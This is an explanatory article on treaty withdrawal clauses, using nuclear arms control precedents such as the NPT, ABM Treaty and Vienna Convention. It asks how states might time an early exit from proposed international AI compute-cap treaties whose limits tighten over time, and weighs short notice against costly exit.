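# Withdrawal clauses and early exit from treaties whose limits are about to tighten

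## What a withdrawal clause does, and why a falling compute cap tests it

A withdrawal clause is the article of a treaty that sets out how a single state may leave. It specifies how far in advance the state must announce its departure (the notice period) and whether it must give reasons. The best-known nuclear arms control treaties require three or six months' notice.

The wording of a withdrawal clause matters little while a treaty demands the same thing of its parties every year. It matters more when the limits are due to tighten, because a state can benefit from the others' restraint during the loose years and leave before the strict ones begin. An *early exit* is a withdrawal timed to take effect before a stricter limit, deadline or penalty does. It would be a constant risk for a kind of treaty that researchers have been drafting since 2023, which would cap the computing power used to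 train AI systems and lower the cap over time. As of December 2026, such treaties exist only as proposals, at least one of which copies its exit terms almost word for word from nuclear arms control.

### Withdrawal, termination, suspension and breach

Withdrawal is a state's lawful departure from a treaty under the treaty's own terms. Termination ends the treaty for all parties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* that when a treaty has only two parties, withdrawal by one also terminates it, since the other cannot be bound to a partner that has left. Suspension pauses some or all of a treaty's duties without ending the treaty. Breach is a failure to do what the treaty still requires.

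Often only the date separates withdrawal from breach. Suppose a state has given six months' notice that it is leaving a compute treaty. Training an oversized model on the last day of the notice period would break the treaty, but training it the next day would not. As Helfer notes, a state remains responsible after it leaves for any breach it committed before then.

### The default rules

Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every party consents. Negotiators can therefore make exit as easy or as hard as they can agree on.

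Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. It is presumed that no party may leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, a party that leaves must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer describes the article as an uneasy compromise among drafters who could not agree which treaties carry an implied right to withdraw. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, had listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely.

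Treaties without a withdrawal clause have a mixed record of holding their members, even though leaving the clause out looks like the strictest option. When North Korea tried in 1997 to quit the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General rejected the withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant. The United States, by contrast, announced its withdrawal from a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, ignoring the twelve-month notice period.

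Article 60 sets out how parties may respond to a material breach, which is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may do the same if they agree unanimously, and any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. A state that gives notice, waits out the notice period and leaves has breached nothing, so Article 60 gives the others no ground for acting against it.

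Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, on narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A reduction written into the treaty is foreseen by definition, so a state that dislikes the lower limit will get little help from Article 62 and will turn to the withdrawal clause instead.

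Article 70 releases a departing state from future performance but leaves intact any rights and liabilities that arose earlier, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This exception lets drafters include a *survival clause*, a provision that keeps some obligations in force for a departed state. Such clauses are common in investment treaties, many of which protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends.

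### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties have their own formula for withdrawal. Lawyers have argued most over the version in Article X(1) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. It gives each party the right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized that party's "supreme interests".

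The departing state judges for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its interests. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, bases this on the wording of the treaty (NPT), which lets a party leave "if it decides" that such events have occurred and requires its notice to list only the events "it regards" as having put its interests in jeopardy. Other states may criticize the decision, but they cannot overrule it. The only limit Joyner finds is the general duty of good faith, which rules out pretext. A 2007 US government working paper conceded much the same, saying that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect" even when the reasons are frivolous. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the NPT, argued in 2005, however, that North Korea's reasons for leaving were too thin to satisfy the clause.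 But when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, citing a changed world rather than any particular event, no state contested its right to leave.

The clause also requires the state to notify all other parties and the UN Security Council three months ahead, with a statement of the events it relies on. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the state skips a step. Helfer treats an exit that ignores the treaty's conditions as ineffective, so the state remains a party. Joyner, following the Japanese scholar Masahiko Asada, regards the notice rules as duties whose violation may call for reparation but does not undo the withdrawal. Under this more lenient reading, a state can leave despite a missing letter or a thin statement of reasons, but it must still wait three months, which narrows the disagreement. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear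 Nonproliferation Treaty*, reported that North Korea declared its exit "effective immediately" on 10 January 2003, but even Asada dates the legal departure to 10 April.

The formula goes back to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Article IV let a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT added requirements that the state explain its decision and notify the Security Council. Later treaties kept the basic test but varied the notice period.

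| Treaty | Notice period | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), Art. XXIII | Two years, expiring no earlier than the end of 1936; one power's notice ends the treaty for all | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963), Art. IV | Three months | No |
| NPT (1968), Art. X | Three months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. XIII | Three months | Yes |
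| ABM Treaty (1972), Art. XV | Six months | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Art. XV | Six months | Yes |
| START I (1991), Art. XVII | Six months | Yes |
| New START (2010), Art. XIV | Three months | Yes |
| Paris Agreement (2015), Art. 28 | One year, and no notice in a party's first three years | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Art. 17 | Twelve months, longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | Yes |

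Helfer reports that the most common notice periods across all kinds of treaties are twelve months and six months. Nuclear arms control treaties between the great powers require six months' notice or less.

### What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is an agreed limit on either the computation used to train an AI system or the chips a state may run outside monitoring. Training computation is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centres.

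The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), uses both. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any run above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. This cluster limit fits the training limits, because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

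Proposals differ widely on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give a figure would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The lowest cap would therefore forbid runs a hundredth the size of the largest to date, and the highest might not restrict any runs for a while.

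### Why the number has to come down

A fixed compute cap becomes looser in effect over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore get more capable from year to year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* permits capabilities that would have required *C* × *g*^*t* at the start. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to *C* / *g*^*t*.

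If *g* is 3, as Scher and colleagues assume, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and the sixteen-chip limit to fewer than two chips. After a third year, a single H100 would exceed the limit.

Nobody knows *g* well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest pooled estimate, 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range from roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. That estimate relies heavily on inference, the running of finished models, whereas a training cap depends on how efficient training is. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, but the figure ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models is used for calibration. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Even on Tadepalli's narrower range, a cap could become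 ten times too loose in anywhere from fourteen months to five and a half years, so a ten-year timetable of reductions fixed today would be a guess.

Progress may be slower under a low cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains are far smaller for small training runs. However, its small runs use 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, eight or nine orders of magnitude below any proposed cap, so this is only a hint about the direction of the effect. The paper also attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one design change, the move to the transformer architecture that current language models use. If gains arrive in jumps that large, a schedule with even steps would match them poorly.

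The drafts provide for reviews of the threshold instead of a fixed timetable for lowering it. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) sets the initial threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti expects that it "will need to be lowered over time" and would have the parties meet at least once a year to review it. The draft also includes the supreme-interests clause, which allows withdrawal with six months' notice. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change the threshold immediately where delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. They would also ban much of the research that raises *g*. If the ban held, it would slow the loosening.

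These designs create different exit problems. Under Miotti's, every state knows when the next review is due. Under the other, a cut might come without warning, so states couldn't time their withdrawal to precede it, but the two states best able to leave could veto the cut instead.

### The date before the cut

If a cap falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP on 1 January and the treaty requires six months' notice, a state that wants to be out before the reduction must announce its withdrawal by the start of the preceding July. Leaving a year earlier would mean giving up a year of the others' restraint, while leaving a year later would mean a year under the lower limit, forgoing training runs it wanted and perhaps handing over chips. Leaving is therefore worth most just before a scheduled reduction. Because every party knows the date, each has reason to wonder whether the others will leave.

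A falling cap won't necessarily lead any state to withdraw, because it binds rivals too. A state may prefer that everyone train smaller models rather than that no one be bound. Leaving early makes sense only if a state expects to gain more from its own freedom than it loses when the others respond.

Three remedies are meant to change that calculation. The first, a longer *notice period*, makes a state that wants to leave before the cut announce its exit earlier, and holds it to the old limit in the meantime. This could lengthen the *response window*, the time the other parties have to answer a breakout before it gives a lasting advantage. *Breakout* here means moving from permitted to prohibited capability, whether openly after leaving or secretly while still a party. The second remedy, an *exit cost*, is any loss a state suffers because it left, whatever it does afterwards. The third, a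 *breakout penalty*, is a consequence fixed in advance for a state that exceeds the limits, whether or not it is still a party. A state that left but stayed under the old cap would incur only the exit cost, while one that remained a party and cheated would face only the penalty.

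## The case for easy exit on short notice

A longer notice period, an exit cost and a breakout penalty all make leaving slower or less attractive. Many scholars of treaty design would warn against making any of them too strict, because a state may refuse to join if it cannot leave later. On this view, a compute agreement should let its parties leave quickly and on their own judgement, and its drafters should accept some early exits in order to have an agreement at all.

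### Exit as insurance

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance policies. A government signing a treaty does not know how burdensome it will be in ten years. A rival may stay outside, voters may change their minds, or the limits may prove harsher than anyone intended. The right to leave caps the potential loss. Helfer argues that more states will therefore ratify, and that they will accept deeper commitments than they would if they could not leave.

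For illustration, suppose a state sees a 70% chance that a compute treaty will turn out well, for a gain of 10, and a 30% chance that it will turn out badly, for a loss of 30. With no right to leave, the treaty's expected value to the state is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the state stays out. If it could leave at once and lose nothing when things went badly, the expected value would be 7. A notice period gives a value in between. If the state loses 5 while waiting to leave, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and the state signs.

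Easy exit should be worth more in a compute agreement than in most treaties, because nobody can say how restrictive a given cap will be in five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on other policies, and so to prefer agreements with a plausible way out.

A state that expects to catch up has a further reason to want an easy exit. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state whose power is growing gives up the chance of a better bargain later when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. The other parties must then offer it concessions or make leaving easier. Finke puts China's models about seven months behind those of the United States. China might therefore see itself in this position, and a compute cap without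 China would achieve little.

Lawful exit is also preferable to secret cheating, which a state might resort to if it cannot leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that states can often shirk their treaty duties in secret, whereas a state that withdraws announces its plans and opens itself to scrutiny. If a government has decided to train a forbidden model, the other parties are better off hearing about it four months ahead than discovering the finished model. This argument also assumes that the government would rather leave openly than cheat, which seems likelier when leaving is quick and easy.

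States have also used exit to bargain. Helfer describes how the United States, in the 1970s and 1980s, used withdrawal and the threat of it to press for changes at the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and later rejoined. A party to a compute treaty could likewise give notice of withdrawal to get a bad rule changed.

### How long the notice should be

The insurance argument explains why a treaty should have an exit. It is much less useful for deciding how fast that exit should be, and the research on that question poses a problem for advocates of short notice.

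In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) linked the design of exit clauses to the problems that treaties address. In a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series, they found exit clauses in 60%. Notice periods tended to be longer in treaties that faced an *enforcement problem*, meaning that each party had an incentive to defect while the others cooperated.

A state has a *commitment problem*, by contrast, when it wants to promise something today but may not want to keep the promise when the time comes. Treaties with that problem tended to have longer waiting periods, during which no party may give notice. Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that Koremenos found both patterns again in later work.

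Long notice suits an enforcement problem because each party may be hurt by another's exit as well as want to leave itself. In the example above, suppose a longer notice period raises the state's own loss from waiting from 5 to 10, which lowers the treaty's value to it from 5.5 to 4. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the partner leaves, and that the state then loses 25 if the departure is sudden but 5 if it has time to prepare. The treaty is then worth 5.5 − 7.5 = −2 with short notice and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 with long notice. A state worried that its partner will leave may therefore sign only if the treaty requires long notice.

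A falling compute cap has both problems. Each state would gain by training larger models while the others held back, and a government that accepts a lower cap for 2030 may regret it in 2029. By Koremenos and Nau's reasoning, such a treaty should have long notice and waiting periods. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, treats details such as the notice period as the means by which states prevent abuse of an exit right.

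States also do not always insist on an exit clause. More than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had none. However, most treaties in the sample had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in larger agreements. Many treaties without an exit clause also offer some other relief. In Koremenos's later sample, only 13 agreements, around 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause (which lets a party suspend particular duties temporarily while remaining a member) and no end date.

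### Whether exit clauses bring in more members

The most direct evidence on participation comes from environmental treaties, which are a fair test because a state can enjoy cleaner air or fuller fisheries without joining. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected 619 agreements, recorded the notice period in each and modelled which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014. Their model treats states and treaties as a network that grows one signature at a time, so it can account for states' influence on one another, such as when a treaty with many members attracts more. It also controls for the treaty's subject and the strictness of its obligations, among other things.

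The baseline is a notice period of exactly twelve months, the default in the Vienna Convention. The odds below come from converting the coefficients in the main model.

| Notice period | Share of treaties | Odds that a state signs, relative to twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| More than twelve months | About 2% | 10.7 times as high |
| Exactly twelve months | About 34% | Baseline |
| Less than twelve months | Just over a quarter | About one-sixth |
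| None stated | About 36% | A little over half |

The last row gives the insurance argument some support. Treaties that state no notice period, which may rule out withdrawal altogether, attracted fewer signatures than treaties with a twelve-month period. But treaties with short notice attracted the fewest, which is not what we would expect if states mainly wanted a quick way out.

The large effect for long notice deserves caution because it is based on only about a dozen treaties (2 percent of 619), and a few popular ones could account for much of it. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on data from 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures. The result for short notice is based on far more treaties, but it is still a correlation, and states may have avoided those treaties for reasons the model does not include.

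Other results from the same model suggest that states like flexibility inside a treaty. On a scale from 0 to 3 that counted reservations, amendment procedures and exceptions, each additional point roughly doubled the odds of signature. Provisions for sanctions or revocation for non-compliance cut the odds to about a seventh. So states seem wary of rigid or strictly enforced treaties, as the insurance argument implies, even though they show no preference for short notice.

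This may not carry over well to AI. An environmental treaty can succeed by gaining members slowly, but a compute treaty depends on a few states with advanced chips, so whether the United States and China would sign matters more than whether the average state would.

Investment treaties provide more evidence on how states treat particular partners. In these treaties, a country that receives foreign investment promises to treat the investors fairly. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit terms of 2,536 of them and calculated how long a state would remain bound if it gave notice the day after ratification. When the investors came from a democracy, the less democratic the receiving country was, the longer the treaty tended to bind both sides. Huikuri and Shim found no such effect when the investors came from an autocracy.

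Their explanation is that democracies want freedom for themselves, because their voters may later demand new policies, but want autocratic partners to be bound. Since the terms apply equally to both sides, democracies have to choose, and they accept a long commitment when they trust the partner less. If the same held for AI, the United States might prefer a slow exit from a compute treaty with China, even if that meant giving up some of its own freedom.

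There is less evidence that exit rights produce deeper limits, and one formal model gives the opposite result. Richardson and Stähler (2018), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, study states that are uncertain about their future domestic politics and may later abandon an agreement. In the model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and full cooperation is never best. By this logic, parties that expected departures might choose a milder cap. The model does not refute Helfer, though, because drafters cannot make exit impossible. A determined state could leave even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause.

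### Who judges a state's supreme interests

Short notice would do little to reassure a government if other states could reject its reasons for leaving. Those who argue from sovereignty therefore defend the self-judging wording of the supreme-interests clause, because a government that believes its survival is at stake won't wait for other states to agree.

Joyner examined what this would mean for Iran, which in 2012 was under sanctions over its nuclear programme. Iranian officials argued that Western states were denying Iran the peaceful nuclear technology the NPT had promised. They also accused the United States and Israel of cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear sites and of killing its scientists, and said that the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance, had become a Western instrument.

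Joyner concluded that Iran could lawfully leave on these grounds, which he thought at least as strong as those the United States had given for leaving the ABM Treaty. Withdrawal would also have removed the main legal basis for calling Iran's nuclear programme unlawful, so a state accused of breaking a treaty can gain a lot by leaving it.

Joyner's argument is about what the NPT permits, but negotiators of a new treaty could write a stricter withdrawal clause. The main reason to copy the NPT's formula is that powerful states have accepted it before and might accept nothing else. But that formula would defer as much to a government that merely disliked next year's cap as to one facing a real emergency.

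### Finke's four months

Finke makes the most specific case for short notice in an AI agreement. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computation used in training. Some states have not joined, and their capacity to build advanced AI is far smaller but not negligible. He also assumes that the signatories have no technical means to shut down one another's AI development, so a state complies mainly to protect its reputation.

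Suppose an outsider that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The signatories need to be free of the limit before the outsider catches up. Finke takes the limit to be roughly what a single American data centre contributes to one of today's largest training runs, and asks how quickly someone could build such a facility. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months. He uses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice.

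With four months' notice, a signatory that reacted on the day an outsider began building a data centre would be free by the time it opened, but with six months' notice the signatory could still be waiting. These timings are approximate, because the signatory might notice the construction late, while the outsider would still have to carry out its training run after the data centre was ready. For a gigawatt site, the same reasoning would allow a notice period of up to a year, which is what one AI draft requires. Finke adds that his figure assumes the signatories cannot reliably foresee or prevent the outsider's build-up, and that construction does not get faster.

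A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Nau's sample of 86 agreements, so most of those treaties required longer notice. The NPT requires only three months.

Finke supports the withdrawal clause only if some outsider has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Otherwise he would have none, and he cites the controversial exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But any party could end the naval treaty after about fourteen years, so it supports a long period without exit better than a permanent ban on exit.

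He also rates withdrawal for extraordinary events low on accuracy, the criterion he weights most heavily. Accuracy here means how well a condition for relaxing the limits tracks whether the risks of AI have been dealt with. The clause is still worth including because it preserves sovereignty, his second priority, and addresses the threat from outside.

### The same clause on the eve of a reduction

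Finke designed his clause for a cap that the parties would raise in steps as AI became safer to develop. A state tempted to leave such an agreement has a reason to wait, because its position will improve if it stays. Under a falling cap, its position gets worse at every step. Four months' notice might therefore work tolerably in Finke's agreement but badly in one whose cap falls.

The wording would not limit the clause to the emergency he has in mind. A party could use it against a rising outsider or to avoid a cut it had agreed to years before. Joyner quotes Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, who objected that North Korea's stated grievances already existed when it joined the NPT and so could not be extraordinary events. For the same reason, a reduction written into a compute treaty would not qualify, but a government could cite a rival's new chip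 factory instead, and nobody could overrule it.

Short notice also helps such a state with its timing. To escape a cut on 1 January, it could announce its departure as late as the start of September, two months later than under a six-month clause. If the treaty limited training runs but not construction, it could lawfully start building data centres long before that and give notice when they were nearly ready. The others would then have four months to respond, which is as long as the fastest construction on record and a third of the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site. Finke chose the period so that signatories could keep ahead of an outsider that was still building, but it protects them much less against a fellow signatory that already has its chips and buildings in place.

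The harm can begin before any state leaves. Helfer warns that states have less reason to invest in compliance if they fear a partner will leave. In a compute treaty, a government might delay handing over chips until it saw whether its rival would stay. Threats to leave also become more dangerous, since a state could offer to stay only if the others postponed the cut.

Drafters persuaded by the insurance argument could still limit when a state may leave. Helfer lists some types of exit clause that allow withdrawal only at fixed intervals or after a specified event. In a compute treaty, that event could be a non-party building a data centre above a certain size. Someone other than the departing state would then have to confirm that this had happened, which conflicts with the sovereignty argument. Alternatively, the treaty could let all the parties raise the cap together when an outsider comes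 close, with inspections continuing. That would address the danger Finke describes without anyone having to leave, but it would not help a government that had simply changed its mind about the risks of AI.

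## The case for making exit costly

After North Korea left the NPT in 2003, many lawyers and governments looked for ways to attach consequences to withdrawal. Most of them conceded that withdrawal was lawful, but they wanted the other parties to agree in advance on what the consequences would be. A government thinking of leaving would then know what to expect, and the remaining parties would not have to improvise in a crisis.

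On the usual reading, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium, provided the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the work. The same plants can make the explosive material for a bomb. The worry is that a state could build them with foreign help while complying with the treaty, then give three months' notice and use them to make weapons. A state that collected chips under a compute treaty and left just before the cap fell would be doing something similar.

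### What the Security Council can do with a notice

George Bunn argued, with two different co-authors, that the NPT's drafters required a departing state to notify the UN Security Council so that the Council could intervene.

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) describes how the negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty arrived at the supreme-interests clause. An American and British draft of 1962 listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right to withdraw based on sovereignty, and he did not want the text to hint at China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. The negotiators compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events".

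The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT's stricter version of the withdrawal clause. Brazil objected in 1968 that the UN Charter gave the Security Council no role in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". The Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was linked to the Council's responsibility for peace and security, and the wording did not change.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can issue binding orders if it finds that a withdrawal threatens the peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude in *NPT Withdrawal* that the Council could delay the withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it, and could even authorize force. Their companion article, *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), lists orders the Council might have given North Korea, such as removing weapons-related equipment or staying in the treaty until the disputes over its compliance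 were resolved. The article adds that the Council keeps this power after the three-month notice period ends.

This seems to contradict Joyner, who holds that other states cannot overrule a government's view of its own supreme interests. Bunn and Timerbaev claim that the Council may judge whether a state's reasons are adequate, but the words "if it decides" in Article X favour Joyner on that point. However, the Council only has to find a threat to the peace, which it could do even if the departing state had excellent reasons. The Council would have this power even if Article X did not mention it, so the notice mainly gives the Council information and three months' warning.

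The Security Council can use this power only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members vetoes. When North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and again when it left in 2003, China preferred negotiations and kept the Council from ordering North Korea to do anything.

### Deciding before anyone leaves

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT, proposed in 2020 that the UN Security Council decide in advance how to respond to withdrawals. As Ford describes the plan in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* (2022), the Council would pass a binding resolution that named no country and treated any notice of withdrawal from the treaty as a threat to the peace. The resolution would also forbid a withdrawing state from making weapons with material or plants that the IAEA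 had been inspecting.

Inspections can continue after a state leaves the NPT only if they have a legal basis outside it. The standard safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use, depends on NPT membership, so a state that leaves can send the inspectors home. Goldschmidt wanted an older type of agreement, which does not depend on membership, to cover every enrichment and plutonium plant in a departing state. He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, to refuse nuclear sales to any buyer that would not accept permanent safeguards. These safeguards would act as a survival clause outside the treaty, keeping inspections in force after withdrawal.

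A standing resolution would also reverse the effect of the veto. At present, a permanent member can veto action against a friendly state that withdraws from a treaty. Once the resolution was in force, that member would need nine votes and the consent of the other four permanent members to lift it. Snapback, the procedure that restores suspended UN sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them suspended, reverses the effect of the veto in the same way. Any penalty not already in the resolution would still need a new vote, and the permanent members would have to agree to the resolution in the first place.

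Ford, who was the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until 2021, sees little chance of that. He believes Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. That is an American official's view of his country's rivals, though China's conduct over North Korea fits it. Russia was more open in 2005, when it told that year's review conference that it favoured political measures to make states answer for withdrawing, as long as nobody revised the treaty.

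Goldschmidt also offered a narrower version, in which a withdrawal notice would count as a threat only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its safeguards agreement. Germany had gone further in 2004, proposing that a state could not withdraw while it was, or was alleged to be, in breach. A finding by inspectors is a fairer test than an allegation, because under the German proposal a rival could keep a state in the treaty just by accusing it.

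Neither test would catch an early exit by a state that had fully complied, such as one that lawfully leaves a compute treaty the day before its cap falls. To deter such a state, the parties would need an exit cost that applies even without a breach.

### Giving back what membership provided

Several proposals would penalize withdrawal by taking back what a state gained as a member. France argued in 2004 that a departing state should stop using the nuclear materials, equipment and technology it had acquired from others while in the treaty and return them to the suppliers. The 25 members of the European Union agreed on a broader position before the 2005 conference. They wanted imported items frozen under IAEA control until they were dismantled or returned, and everything else the state had developed for peaceful purposes kept under inspection.

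The argument is partly about fairness, because a state that gets nuclear equipment by promising to use it peacefully should not keep it after dropping that promise. Suppliers also need protection. The NPT bars them from exports that could help a non-nuclear state build a bomb unless the resulting facilities are under safeguards. If a customer leaves the treaty and ends inspections, a supplier that acted in good faith may itself appear to have broken the treaty.

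A return rule might recover little. Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that North Korea would have had much to hand over. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, starting long before North Korea joined the NPT. But the plutonium came from the fuel of a reactor that North Korea had copied from a published British design, and the uranium probably came from its own mines. Germany also wanted "know-how" to stay in peaceful use, which would be very hard to check.

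A rule that everything stays under inspection, as the EU proposed, would also cover home-built plants. But it needs inspectors on the ground, and North Korea expelled them shortly before announcing its exit. With chips too, a state that relied on imports would have hardware to return, while one that made its own would have little, and neither could give back what its engineers had learned.

### Answering for earlier breaches

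The least controversial proposal was that a state that has withdrawn should remain liable for violations it committed as a member. France, Germany, Japan and the United States supported this, although the Vienna Convention already provides for it.

A panel of former leaders, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, tried to give the principle some force by recommending that any notice of withdrawal "should prompt immediate verification" of the state's compliance, on the Council's orders if necessary. Inspectors still have a right of access during the notice period, but North Korea offered no inspections in the three months after its 1993 notice. If a treaty required a full inspection as soon as a state gave notice, such a refusal would at least be a new breach, recorded before the state's withdrawal took effect. But this requirement would have no effect on a state that had kept the rules.

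### Acting without the Council

Ford proposes that willing governments do what the Council will not and announce, before any state gives notice, that they will act together against a state whose withdrawal endangers the peace. Each government would also pass a law that automatically imposed sanctions on a state that withdrew after breaking the treaty. The IAEA, the Council or the government's own officials could determine that a breach had occurred, and the law would also apply if those officials judged the withdrawal a threat to national security.

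Under Ford's proposals, alliances would agree that an exit by a violator, or by a state hostile to one of their members, endangers every member. Such an exit could then justify a request for help under NATO's mutual defence clause. Exporters would write return clauses into their nuclear contracts and treat a buyer's refusal to sign as a warning. Ford would also reassure allies, because an ally that trusts American protection has less reason to want its own nuclear weapons.

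No permanent member of the Security Council could veto any of this, and a law already in force would save time. Ford points out that the Council took no action over North Korea's exit until the country tested a nuclear bomb three years later. He concedes that his plan would work less well than binding resolutions.

Ford's plan has other weaknesses. The departing state's adversaries would decide whether it had broken the treaty, and the sanctions would hurt only a state that needed to trade with them. Ford also builds the coalition around the United States, so it would be of little use if the United States left.

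### What governments adopted

Very little of this became policy. In Resolution 1887, passed in September 2009, the Security Council "encouraged" nuclear suppliers to secure the return of their exports if the buyer left the NPT, and "urged" states to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. Ford, who highlights those two verbs, calls the measure non-binding and says it was the only step of this kind anyone had taken by 2022. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, which commits it to a discussion, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which was already the law.

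The NPT's members had their own chances to go further. They review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus, so one government can block it. The French and German papers went to a preparatory meeting in 2004, which ended in disagreement over other matters. At the 2005 conference, the EU, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and the United States all pressed for a firmer response to withdrawal. The US delegation also called withdrawal a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev thought inconsistent with the American position in the 1960s. The conference reached no substantive conclusions on any issue.

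The 2010 conference agreed on an outcome, but according to Ford it added no penalty for leaving. The United Nations notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences could not agree on the substantive part of a final document. In 2022 Russia blocked consensus over language about its takeover of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Eleven countries that call themselves the Vienna Group of Ten raised the subject of withdrawal again in a 2024 working paper for the next conference, *Addressing "Vienna issues"*, whose title includes "discouraging withdrawal".

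That conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the conference president had removed an earlier passage about US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

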